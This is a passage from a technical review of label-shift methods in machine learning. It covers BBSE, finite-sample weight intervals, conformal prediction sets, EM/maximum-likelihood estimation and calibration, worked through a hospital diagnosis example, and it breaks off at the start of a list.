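The term in $n$ reflects the difficulty of learning what each class looks like, and the term in $m$ reflects the difficulty of learning the target's class shares. Learning the shares is much easier. With four dimensions and $\alpha=1$, it takes a million source examples to bring the first term down to 0.01, but only 100 unlabelled target examples to bring the second term to the same value. More target examples beyond that don't improve the rate.

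If the target examples have labels, $n+m$ replaces $n$ in the first term and nothing else changes. Maity and colleagues conclude that, given enough unlabelled target data, a labelled source example is as useful as a labelled target one. They also prove that estimating the weights by BBSE and then reweighting achieves the optimal rate if the confusion matrix is invertible.

BBSE can still be improved on, because a rate ignores constant factors such as $\sigma_{\min}$. The classifier that flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy achieves the same rate as the good one but needs 70 times as many target patients. Target labels also reduce the error by a constant factor. In the running example, 1,000 labelled target patients would give the estimated prevalence a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 2.6 for BBSE.

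Maity and colleagues also assume that neither class is rare, in the source or the target. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) drops that assumption. In its one-dimensional setting, the smallest achievable excess risk falls with the cube root of the number of minority-class examples, and the lower bound doesn't depend on the number of majority-class examples. With 10,000 examples, 100 of them from the minority class, the bound is nearly five times as high as Maity and colleagues' formula gives for the same total.

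Something similar holds for the weights. If the hospital added 9,000 healthy patients to its 1,000 source patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence would fall only from 2.6 points to 2.5. Replacing 400 of the original 900 healthy patients with sick ones would lower it to 2.2.

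## How can uncertainty about the weights be turned into a guarantee?

The hospital needs a range around its estimated weight of 3 for the sick to know how much higher than 9.5% its target error might be. Suppose it knows the confusion matrix exactly, but knows only that the true flagged share in the target lies between 25% and 30%. Prevalence then lies between 26.7% and 33.3%, the weight for the sick between 2.67 and 3.33, and the target error between 9% and 10%. If the range for the flagged share contains the true value 95% of the time, so does the range for the error.

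In practice the hospital has to estimate the confusion matrix too. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) finds that some standard formulas leave out the uncertainty in the training sample. In the running example, with 1,000 patients in each sample, ignoring the uncertainty from the source patients would shrink the standard error of the prevalence from 2.6 points to 1.9. The paper suggests the bootstrap instead, which means redrawing patients at random from the samples many times, repeating the estimate each time, and reporting the range that covers most of the results.

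Li and colleagues object that the bootstrap is only approximate in small samples, needs hundreds or thousands of refits, and provides no method for building a joint region for many weights. The amount of computation is a weak objection for BBSE with a fixed classifier, because each refit only requires recounting predictions and solving a few equations. But the bootstrap can't guarantee 95% coverage at a given sample size.

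### From counts to a range of weights

A guarantee can start with confidence intervals computed from the counts. If 80 of 1,000 source patients are sick and flagged, a Clopper-Pearson interval contains every value of the true share for which a count of 80 would not be too surprising. This interval is valid at any sample size. With two classes, the hospital needs six intervals, four for the shares in the confusion matrix and two for the shares of target predictions. To be 95% sure that all six contain their true shares, it sets each one's failure probability to 5%/6, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances.

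| Share | Observed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source: sick and flagged | 8.0% | 5.9% to 10.5% |
| Source: healthy and flagged | 4.5% | 3.0% to 6.5% |
| Source: sick and cleared | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Source: healthy and cleared | 85.5% | 82.3% to 88.3% |
| Target: flagged | 27.5% | 23.8% to 31.4% |
| Target: cleared | 72.5% | 68.6% to 76.2% |

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, carry these intervals through Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations. Subtracting a multiple of the first BBSE equation from the second removes the weight for the sick and leaves one equation for the weight for the healthy. Putting that answer back into the first equation gives the other weight. At each step, Si and colleagues compute the smallest and largest results that the intervals allow. Writing a line under a quantity for its lower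 limit and a line over it for its upper limit, the smallest weight for the healthy is

$$\underline w_{\text{healthy}}=\frac{\underline\mu_2-\overline C_{21}\,\overline\mu_1/\underline C_{11}}{\overline C_{22}-\underline C_{21}\,\underline C_{12}/\overline C_{11}}=0.57$$

The final intervals are 1.68 to 5.03 for the sick and 0.57 to 0.94 for the healthy. They contain the true weights whenever the six starting intervals are right. The procedure fails if the lower limit of a divisor falls to zero, which can happen when the classifier is weak.

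These intervals are wider than they need to be. The lower limit is calculated with $C_{21}$, the share of patients who are sick and cleared, set to 3.5% in the numerator and 1.0% in the denominator. $C_{21}$ can have only one value, so no confusion matrix could produce that limit. The excess width grows with the number of classes, because more classes require more elimination steps.

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed leaving the equations unsolved and collecting every set of weights that is compatible with the intervals. For given weights, the sum $\sum_j C_{ij}w_j$ can take any value between the one with all the lower limits and the one with all the upper limits. The weights are compatible with row $i$ if that range overlaps the interval for $\mu_i$. This gives two inequalities per row:

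$$\sum_j \overline C_{ij}\,w_j\ge\underline\mu_i,\qquad \sum_j \underline C_{ij}\,w_j\le\overline\mu_i,\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Each row involves different entries of the matrix, so if every row passes separately, one can pick a single matrix that satisfies all the equations together. The inequalities therefore describe the compatible weights exactly. In the running example they are

$$\begin{aligned}
0.105\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.065\,w_{\text{healthy}}&\ge 0.238, & 0.059\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.030\,w_{\text{healthy}}&\le 0.314\\
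0.035\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.883\,w_{\text{healthy}}&\ge 0.686, & 0.010\,w_{\text{sick}}+0.823\,w_{\text{healthy}}&\le 0.762
\end{aligned}$$

Li and colleagues get an interval for each class's weight by finding the smallest and largest values that the inequalities allow. This takes two linear programs per class, each of which minimises or maximises a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Here the intervals are 1.71 to 5.03 for the sick and 0.58 to 0.90 for the healthy.

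The intervals from the linear programs are never wider than those from elimination. When elimination works, its intervals form a box containing every solution that the matrix and share intervals allow, and the linear programs find the smallest such box.

In Li and colleagues' simulations with two classes, the intervals from elimination were typically about 23% longer than those from linear programs. With 200 or more classes, they were typically about 1,900 times longer. For 500 classes, the linear programs took 1.7 seconds and elimination took 0.3 seconds.

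The region is smaller than the box, which includes combinations that the inequalities rule out, such as a weight of 5.03 for the sick and 0.90 for the healthy. But the region still contains some impossible combinations, such as 4.8 and 0.86, which would make the target shares add up to 125%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the shares to add up to 100% would shrink the region. They left this requirement out because, in their formulation, the region would no longer have straight edges and linear programming would not apply.

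If a class is very rare in the source, every interval in its column may include zero, and the data then place no upper limit on its weight. In that case, Li and colleagues cap the weight at 500, a number that doesn't come from the data. They never needed the cap in their experiments.

### A bound on the target error

The hospital can bound its target error in the same way. The error is the share of target patients who are sick and cleared, $C_{21}w_{\text{sick}}$, plus the share who are healthy and flagged, $C_{12}w_{\text{healthy}}$. If we treat each product $C_{ij}w_j$ as a single unknown, the problem stays linear, and two more linear programs give a range of 4.3% to 20.5%. The usual large-sample approximation gives about 6.5% to 12.5%.

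This guaranteed range is wide. Even without target data, the hospital would know that its error can't exceed the larger of the two class-wise errors, and it could use its 100 sick source patients to show with 95% confidence that this larger error is below 28%. With 10,000 patients in each sample, the guaranteed range narrows to about 7.5% to 12%.

The choice of starting intervals can matter more than the way they are combined. With two classes, the hospital needs only three intervals, for the detection rate, the false positive rate and the share flagged. The worst combinations of values within them give a prevalence between 21% and 42% and a target error between 5.4% and 16.4%. Li and colleagues prove that their region is the smallest possible, but only for given intervals on the entries of $C$ and $\mu$.

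*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) had already stated a finite-sample interval for the target class shares, though the only earlier finite-sample work Li and colleagues know of is Si and colleagues' method. It applied the interval to underwater camera images, with 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and 329,832 from 2014, when the share of plankton was different. The interval contained the 2014 hand count of plankton, while the classifier's raw count was wrong. On the same data, *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) found the prediction-powered interval far wider than those of the other methods it tried.

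However, the theorem can't be right as printed. Its margin of error adds the error in the within-class rates to the error in the predicted shares, but doesn't divide by anything like the detection rate minus the false positive rate. For the classifier that flags 55% of the sick and 45% of the healthy, with unlimited source data and 1,000 target patients, the formula gives a margin of about 4 points. The standard error of the estimated prevalence is 16 points, so the interval would contain the true prevalence only about a fifth of the time. The formula is safer for accurate classifiers because its other steps are cautious.

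### Sets of labels instead of single labels

A doctor may care less about the average error than about which diagnoses to consider for a particular patient. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a classifier gives each of ten diagnoses a probability. Define the score of a diagnosis as 1 minus its probability, so that a high score means the classifier finds it implausible. The procedure then has three steps:

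1. Take 99 labelled patients who were not used for training (the calibration set) and compute the score of each one's true diagnosis.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that this holds for any sample size and any model. A bad model produces large sets, but they contain the true diagnosis just as often.

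The 90% is an average over patients, and label shift changes the average. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 72% of sick patients and 92% of healthy ones. The average is then 90% in the source, where 10% of patients are sick, and 86% in the target, where 30% are.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, repair this by weighting the calibration scores. Write $r_i$ for the score of calibration patient $i$ and $\alpha$ for the permitted failure rate, here 10%. To decide whether to include a candidate label $y$, find the smallest threshold $t$ for which

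$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,r_i\le t} w(y_i)}{\sum_i w(y_i)+w(y)}\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

and include $y$ if its score is at most $t$. (If no calibration score is high enough, the threshold is 1 and the label goes in.) The extra $w(y)$ in the denominator stands for the new patient, who would carry that weight if $y$ were the true label. With equal weights and 99 patients, the rule picks the 90th score again. In the running example the sick make up 10% of the calibration patients but 30% of the total weight, as in the target.

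With the true weights, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, whatever the sample size. With estimated weights, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this only in the limit as the data used to estimate the weights grows to infinity. They tested the method on wine quality data, changing the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Unweighted sets fell well short of the intended coverage, true weights restored it, and BBSE weights did slightly worse than true ones.

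We can also avoid weights by computing a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration patients. Under label shift, each class's scores have the same distribution in the target as in the source, so the sets contain the truth for 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, and therefore for 90% of any mixture. This guarantee is exact, and the method needs no target data. Podkopaev and Ramdas warn that the sets tend to be larger, especially when the classes overlap, and that splitting the calibration data wastes information when there are many classes. At the 90% level, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples ends up in every set.

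### Taking the worst case

To keep a finite-sample guarantee with unknown weights, Li and colleagues compute the threshold for every set of weights in their region and use the largest. The resulting set contains the true label with probability at least

$$1-\delta-\alpha$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the region misses the true weights. The proof takes two lines. If the region contains the true weights, the worst-case set contains the set that the true weights would have given, which fails with probability at most $\alpha$. The region itself fails with probability at most $\delta$. A 95% region combined with 90% sets therefore guarantees only 85%, so Li and colleagues choose a much smaller $\delta$, 1 in 5,000. That widens the region, but it costs almost nothing in guaranteed coverage. A smaller region at the same $\delta$ can only shrink the sets.

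Ordinary conformal coverage is an average over calibration samples, so a hospital with an unlucky sample could keep using prediction sets that contain the truth only 85% of the time. Si and colleagues require coverage to reach the target level for all but a small fraction of calibration samples, a stricter guarantee called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The method randomly discards calibration data until what remains resembles the target. With a largest weight of 3, it keeps every sick patient and keeps each healthy one with probability 0.778/3, or 26%. From 1,000 source patients this leaves about 333, of whom 30% are sick. Because the weights are uncertain, the method uses the worst case over the elimination intervals.

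In 2023 experiments on five datasets, including chest X-rays in which one of six diagnoses rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases, the method met its guarantee in every setting, but a version that treated the estimated weights as exact did not. When the shift was small and data was limited, the method's prediction sets were about as large as those from a much cruder worst-case bound.

### The 2026 experiments

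Li and colleagues compared the approaches on two image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), one of news texts (AGNews) and one of news articles with pictures (N24News, 24 classes). For each dataset, they combined seven strengths of label shift with eight sample sizes between 1,000 and 8,000, and ran each of the 56 settings 1,000 times (ten classifiers with 100 random draws each). The source classes were nearly equal in size. With ten classes, the most extreme shift made one class about 99% of the target on average.

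Coverage fell below 90% under the two most extreme shifts when the conformal sets used plain BBSE weights. Sets based on the worst case over the region kept coverage above 90% and were not much larger than those from the true weights. Sets based on the worst case over either box also kept coverage above 90%, but were considerably larger.

The guarantee doesn't cover the sets that performed best. Finding the exact worst case over the region can take as many rounds of optimisation as there are calibration examples, so Li and colleagues drew 1,000 random points from the region and used the largest threshold among them. The true worst case may lie between the sampled points, which would make that threshold too low. They computed the worst case exactly for the boxes, so a user who needs the guarantee has to accept the larger sets that the boxes produce. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their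 sets with those from separate thresholds for each class, a simpler method with an exact guarantee, so their results don't show how much the weights improve on it.

All these shifts were artificial. For a natural one, Li and colleagues used nuImages, a collection of street images for autonomous driving, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target. They cropped out individual objects and sorted them into 15 classes with a classifier that was right 95% of the time. Cars made up 40% of objects in Singapore and 56% in Boston, while motorcycles made up 6% and 1%. Trailers made up 0.15% in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, which gave them a weight of 26.

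Here even the true weights gave less than 90% coverage. They would have reached 90% under exact label shift, so objects of the same class probably look different in the two cities. The BBSE weights also fell short. The worst-case sets reached 90%, but their guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes exact label shift.

A simulation suggests why they did. Li and colleagues generated five overlapping classes and gave each class 20% more variance in the target data than in the source data, which violates the label shift assumption. The intended coverage was again 90%.

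| Examples in each sample | True weights | BBSE weights | Worst case over the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

With few examples, the region is wide enough to make up for the violation by accident. More data shrinks the region but not the violation, so coverage gets worse as the sample grows. A hospital could find its prediction sets reliable in a small pilot, then lose that reliability as it collects data from more patients.

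## Does maximum likelihood estimate the weights better than the confusion matrix?

Maximum likelihood usually estimates the weights better if the class shares have changed a lot and the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated. With the raw probabilities of a typical neural network, BBSE is safer. If the classifier outputs only flags, as in the running example so far, the two methods give the same answer.

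Maximum likelihood label shift estimation (MLLS) uses each patient's predicted probability of disease and finds the weights that make the unlabelled target data most probable. BBSE with hard predictions instead counts a patient with a 51% probability the same as one with 99%, and its soft version uses only average probabilities.

### Correcting a single probability

Suppose the classifier gives a patient a 40% probability of disease, and that 40% of source patients with such an X-ray really are sick. The same X-ray should mean something different in the target, where the disease is three times as common. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of inputs within a class in each population:

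$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)},\qquad q(x\mid y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y)}$$

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Equating the right-hand sides and solving for $q(y\mid x)$ gives $w(y)\,p(y\mid x)$ times $p(x)/q(x)$. That last factor is the same for every class, so we can find it from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}w(y')\,p(y'\mid x)}$$

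This is posterior correction, which requires no retraining. For the patient at 40%, the two products are 3 × 0.40 = 1.2 and 0.778 × 0.60 = 0.467, so the corrected probability is 1.2/1.667 = 72%. Any source probability above 20.6% ends up above 50%, so patients between 20.6% and 50% move from "healthy" to "sick".

The correction aims to minimize total mistakes, so it can miss more cases of a class that has become rare. If prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, a source probability of 64% would drop to 14%. A classifier whose highest source probability is 64% would then call everybody healthy. Its error rate would fall from about 5% to 1%, but it would detect no patients. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, found a milder version of this effect on image data. When a few classes dominated the target, correcting the outputs raised accuracy slightly,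 but the detection rate averaged over all classes fell significantly. A hospital that worries more about missed patients can keep the corrected probabilities and lower its decision threshold.

### Repeating the correction

Posterior correction needs the target prevalence, which the hospital doesn't know. Saerens and colleagues got round this in 2002 by alternating two steps:

1. Correct every target patient's probabilities using the current estimate of the class shares, starting from the source shares.
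2. Average the corrected probabilities over all target patients, and take the result as the new estimate.

The hospital repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. This is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting a model when some of the data are missing, in this case the target labels.

In the running example, the starting probabilities come from the confusion matrix. Among source patients, 64% of those flagged and 2.3% of those cleared are sick. The classifier flags 27.5% of target patients.

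| Round | Prevalence assumed | Sick if flagged | Sick if cleared | Average over target patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 19.3% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 79% | 4.8% | 25.3% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 84% | 6.6% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 28.0% | 86% | 7.6% | 29.2% |
| Limit | 30% | 87% | 8.3% | 30% |

The first average, 19.3%, is the prevalence the hospital would infer under covariate shift, which leaves the probability of disease given a flag unchanged. The later rounds account for that probability being higher when the disease is more common. The estimate reaches 29.9% by the sixth round and settles at 30%, the same as BBSE's estimate.

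The two methods differ when BBSE's estimate of prevalence is negative. EM averages probabilities, so its estimate can't go below zero and would gradually approach 0% instead.

In Saerens and colleagues' experiments, EM looked clearly better than the confusion matrix. On the artificial data with a true share of 10%, EM's estimate averaged 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for the confusion matrix. They also trained networks on three small medical datasets, using 50 cases from each class, and tested them on samples in which one class had a 20% share. For diabetes, EM estimated 24.8% and the confusion matrix 31.3%. Correcting the outputs with EM's estimate raised accuracy on diabetes from 67.4% to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% using the true shares. For liver disorders, the confusion matrix was closer, at 21.5% against EM's 24.6%. But their confusion matrices came from the training data, so these results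 are weak evidence of how EM compares with BBSE done properly.

### Why EM cannot get stuck

EM climbs the likelihood, the probability of the target data as a function of the class shares. Under label shift, the target probability of an input is

$$q(x)=\sum_y q(y)\,p(x\mid y)=p(x)\sum_y w(y)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ doesn't depend on the weights, so we can drop it. This is why the method never has to model what an X-ray looks like. For $m$ target patients, what remains to maximise is

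$$L(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\sum_y w(y)\,p(y\mid x_k)$$

over non-negative weights whose implied target shares add up to 1.

EM can't get stuck at a local maximum, a peak lower than the highest one, because the log-likelihood is a concave function of the weights, meaning that its graph never curves upwards. The inner sum is linear in the weights, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A concave function can't have a second, lower peak, because the straight line from that peak to the higher one would run above the graph. Any standard method for concave problems will therefore find the maximum, and EM is a convenient one. Saerens and colleagues had warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, although they never saw it happen. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar ruled this out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat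 at Label Shift Adaptation*, and Garg and colleagues credit du Plessis and Sugiyama with the same observation in 2014.

In the running example, up to a constant, the average over target patients is

$$0.275\,\log(0.05+0.75\,\pi)+0.725\,\log(0.95-0.75\,\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. Its slope is zero only when $0.05+0.75\,\pi=0.275$. That is the flagged-share equation behind the Rogan-Gladen estimator, so EM and BBSE have to agree here.

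A concave function can have more than one maximizer. In the earlier four-class counterexample, two different populations produce the same predictions, so they have the same likelihood, and EM's answer depends on where it starts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) finds the same problem when the label is a number and the inputs take a limited set of categorical values. EM fits the inputs perfectly from every starting distribution, but different starts can give different label distributions.

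### Calibration and how to repair it

MLLS treats the classifier's predicted probabilities as correct, so they must be calibrated. This means that among source patients who receive the same predicted probabilities, the classes must occur with those frequencies. Garg and colleagues use the strict form, called canonical calibration, which applies to the whole list of class probabilities at once. They show that calibrating each class separately isn't enough.

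Calibration is different from accuracy. A program that gives every patient a 10% probability of disease is perfectly calibrated in the source but useless. The 64% and 2.3% in the running example are also calibrated, even though patients with very different X-rays get the same probability.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores $z_y$ by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, $T=2$ turns a probability of 90% into 75% and leaves 50% unchanged. The developer picks the $T$ that makes the labels of held-out source examples most probable.

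One number can't correct a general lean towards some classes. Bias-corrected temperature scaling therefore adds a constant $b_y$ for each class:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_y/T+b_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(z_{y'}/T+b_{y'})}$$

Vector scaling goes one step further and gives each class its own multiplier as well as its own constant.

Uncorrected systematic bias in a classifier's probabilities can make EM estimate a shift that doesn't exist. Suppose the classifier gives flagged patients an 80% probability of disease when only 64% of them are sick, while its probabilities for cleared patients are accurate. EM would then estimate a prevalence of 13.3% in new patients from the source population, where the true prevalence is 10%.

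Alexandari and colleagues partly remedy this by changing the source shares that EM starts from and divides by. They average the classifier's probabilities over held-out source patients instead of counting labels, and the average here is 12%. They prove that, with enough data, only this choice makes EM return weights of 1 when nothing has changed.

The choice between counting source labels and averaging predicted probabilities to estimate the source shares can greatly affect accuracy. On photographs of retinas graded for diabetic eye disease, posterior correction with plain temperature scaling and counted shares lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points when half of the target eyes were healthy, and by about 92 points when 90% were. With averaged probabilities, the correction raised accuracy by about 2 points in both cases. After bias-corrected calibration, the two choices gave the same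 accuracy.

Averaging doesn't remove the bias when there is a real shift. In the example with the 80% probabilities, it gives sick patients a weight of 2.55 instead of the correct 3. Zhang and colleagues got better weights from poorly calibrated networks by dividing the estimated target shares by the counted source shares. In the example, that would give a weight of 3.06, but it would also give 1.2 instead of 1 if there were no shift. It is better to correct the bias in the probabilities.

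*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) extends the point to models that classify without any training on the task. Such a model's probabilities reflect its own class shares, so the correction should divide by those, whatever the shares in the training data. In a simulation with exactly calibrated probabilities, EM estimated the target shares almost as accurately as counting the true labels would have. Its estimates got steadily worse as an earlier filtering step excluded more of the true labels, because posterior correction can't raise a probability of zero.

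### The 2020 comparison

Alexandari and colleagues (2020) compared EM with BBSE and RLLS. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks and held out 10,000 labelled images, which they used to calibrate the probabilities and estimate the confusion matrices. They drew the target's class shares at random, with strong, moderate or mild shifts, and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the median squared error of the weights, averaged over the ten classes, for strong shifts with 8,000 source and 8,000 target images.

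| Calibration | EM | BBSE (soft) | RLLS (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

EM's error is almost nine times that of soft BBSE without calibration, but only about a fifth of it when the calibration includes bias correction. Calibration makes almost no difference to the other two methods, which already allow for the classifier's mistakes.

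Plain temperature scaling barely helps EM, but expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, doesn't show this. It depends only on the classifier's confidence in its top prediction and how often that prediction is right, while EM uses the probabilities of every class. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut expected calibration error from 2.7% to 1.0%. Adding the bias terms cut it only to 0.9% but reduced EM's squared error more than thirtyfold. Alexandari and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of held-out labels was a better guide to how much a calibration method would help.

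When the shift was mild, bias-corrected EM and soft BBSE had nearly the same error on CIFAR-10, 0.00047 and 0.00048. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, RLLS was sometimes more accurate than EM. With mild shifts and 10,000 images in each sample, RLLS's error after bias-corrected calibration was 0.073, against 0.088 for EM. With 7,000 images, EM had the lower error, 0.092 against 0.109. The extra data reduced RLLS's error by a third and hardly changed EM's, which suggests that imperfect calibration had become EM's main source of error. Under strong shifts, EM was still clearly more accurate, with an error of 0.116 against 0.236 for RLLS.

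These are errors in the weights. Alexandari and colleagues did not retrain any classifiers, partly because retraining takes a lot of computation and partly because of evidence that weighted training works poorly in deep networks. They reported accuracy only for EM followed by posterior correction. They mention that correcting the outputs with BBSE's and RLLS's weights gave similar overall trends, but they left those results out because, with uncalibrated probabilities, the correction sometimes lowered accuracy, which might have made the other methods look harmful.

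Researchers who want the prevalence for its own sake have reached much the same view of EM. *Quantification via Gaussian Latent Space Representations* (2025) ranks EM among the most competitive methods but notes that it relies heavily on calibration. In *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025), several methods became less precise and less accurate as more bias was deliberately added to a classifier's probabilities. On antibody test data, EM was a close second in precision and about as accurate as the top method. According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), calibration and prevalence estimation are closely linked, since a method for calibrating under a shift can also estimate prevalence, and vice versa.

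### What BBSE loses

Garg and colleagues showed in 2020 that calibrated EM (MLLS) and BBSE both reweight the source to match the target's distribution of some output $z$. BBSE takes the predicted class as $z$ and solves equations, while MLLS takes the full list of probabilities. This difference explains why MLLS can beat BBSE even though both rest on the same assumption.

To see that MLLS is matching distributions, suppose the classifier is calibrated. Source examples with output $z$ then belong to class $y$ with probability $z_y$, so reweighting changes the frequency of $z$ to

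$$p_w(z)=p(z)\sum_y w(y)\,z_y$$

MLLS maximises the logarithm of the sum, averaged over the target data. Since $p(z)$ doesn't depend on the weights, this chooses the $p_w$ that makes the target's outputs most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $p_w$ describes the target's outputs.

Garg and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones under two conditions:

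- The classifier is canonically calibrated on the source.
- The distributions of its outputs within each class are linearly independent, even after ignoring outputs that have probability zero.

For a calibrated classifier, the second condition holds if and only if the soft confusion matrix is invertible. MLLS therefore requires calibration in addition to everything that soft BBSE requires.

MLLS uses finer probabilities than the confusion matrix provides and fits the weights by maximum likelihood, and either difference could explain its advantage over BBSE. Garg and colleagues separated the two by running MLLS on probabilities read off the confusion matrix, as in the running example. This version performed about as well as BBSE in every setting on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With bias-corrected probabilities, MLLS's squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. The advantage therefore comes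 almost entirely from the finer probabilities rather than from the likelihood itself.

Using only the predicted class loses more information under some shifts than others. Their artificial data have one input, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in one class and on −1 in the other. By the usual large-sample approximation, if the first class makes up 30% of the target, estimating its share from predicted classes takes about 1.25 times as many unlabelled examples as estimating it equally precisely from probabilities. If the class makes up 1%, it takes about 4.7 times as many, because the classifier mislabels 16% of the common class and these mistakes far outnumber the members of the rare class. An example whose input is far enough on the rare class's side almost certainly belongs to that class, but only its probability shows this. This fits the CIFAR-10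 experiments, where EM's lead was large under strong shifts and vanished under mild ones.

### What miscalibration costs

Garg and colleagues also bound the error in the weights. Up to constants, and with high probability,

$$\|\hat w-w\|\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\sigma_f}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\mathcal E(f)\right)$$

The first term comes from having only $m$ target examples. In the second, $\mathcal E(f)$ is the root-mean-square distance between the classifier's probabilities and calibrated ones. The divisor $\sigma_f$ measures the curvature of the likelihood. It has the same role as the smallest singular value in BBSE, and it shrinks when the probabilities are coarse.

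If the hospital calibrates with $n$ source patients, $\mathcal E(f)$ is at most the smallest error that its calibration method can achieve, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. With temperature scaling, that smallest error may be well above zero, and more data will not lower it. BBSE has no such minimum error. This difference would explain why more images helped RLLS but barely helped EM on CIFAR-100.

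Their two-class artificial example shows how the bias arises. The source has equal numbers from each class, and the classifier predicts a class from the sign of the input. It is right a fraction $s$ of the time, which is 84% with centres at 1 and −1, and it always reports the same confidence $r$. If a class's true target share is $\alpha$, then even with unlimited data

$$\text{estimated share}-\alpha=\frac{(1-2\alpha)(r-s)}{2r-1}$$

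Suppose $\alpha$ is 30% and the classifier's confidence is 95%. MLLS will estimate 34.8%. If the confidence is 100%, MLLS will estimate 36.3%, which is the share of examples predicted to be in that class. EM corrects for mistakes only to the extent that the classifier's confidence allows for them, so overconfidence makes the shift look smaller than it is. The error is zero only if $r=s$ or the shares haven't changed. BBSE would estimate 30% at any confidence level, because it measures $s$ directly.

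### Later estimators

A developer may reasonably want EM's precision without depending on calibration. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, start from the reweighting identity, applied to a function $h$ of the input:

$$\mathbb E_p[\,w(y)\,h(x)\,]=\mathbb E_q[\,h(x)\,]$$

Soft BBSE uses the predicted probabilities as $h$. ELSA uses differences between class probabilities, divided by a factor that is larger for inputs likely to belong to heavily weighted classes, where the source average is noisiest. That factor depends on the unknown weights, so the algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly solves a small set of linear equations. Because the equation holds for any $h$, miscalibrated probabilities make the answer less precise but don't bias it.

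ELSA assumes label shift and an invertible matrix, much as BBSE does. Its error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ when the two samples grow in proportion, and it is approximately normal in large samples. ELSA only approximates the choice of $h$ that gives the lowest possible variance, because Tian and colleagues replaced a complicated part of the formula with something simpler. They left the best choice to future work.

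In Tian and colleagues' 2023 experiments on MNIST, with moderate shifts and 5,000 images in each sample, ELSA's squared error was 44% lower than that of RLLS. ELSA also beat EM without calibration in the main comparisons, but Tian and colleagues claim only that it is competitive with well-calibrated EM. It was faster, taking under 2.5 seconds on a laptop for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in each sample, while EM took about 10 seconds with bias-corrected temperature scaling and over 20 with vector scaling. That saving is small compared with the time it takes to train the network, unless the weights need frequent updates. The stronger argument for ELSA is that it doesn't require choosing among calibration methods that give different answers.

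*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tackles overconfidence during training instead. It adds a penalty to the classifier's loss that grows as the predicted probabilities get more extreme, then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood as before. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this method had a lower squared error than MLLS over a wide range of shifts and sample sizes. It was also more robust to blurring or brightening some of the images, which breaks the label shift assumption.

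The method requires control over training, so a hospital couldn't use it with a vendor's finished software. The penalty also has to be the right size. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would learn the true probabilities from the ordinary loss, and the penalty would make its predictions less accurate. Wu and colleagues bound the distance between the estimated weights and the ones their classifier would give with unlimited data, but those can still differ from the true weights if the classifier is miscalibrated. The condition they label "calibration" is actually Garg and colleagues' invertibility condition.

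The newest of the three, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces EM's repeated averaging with a running count. It works in three stages:

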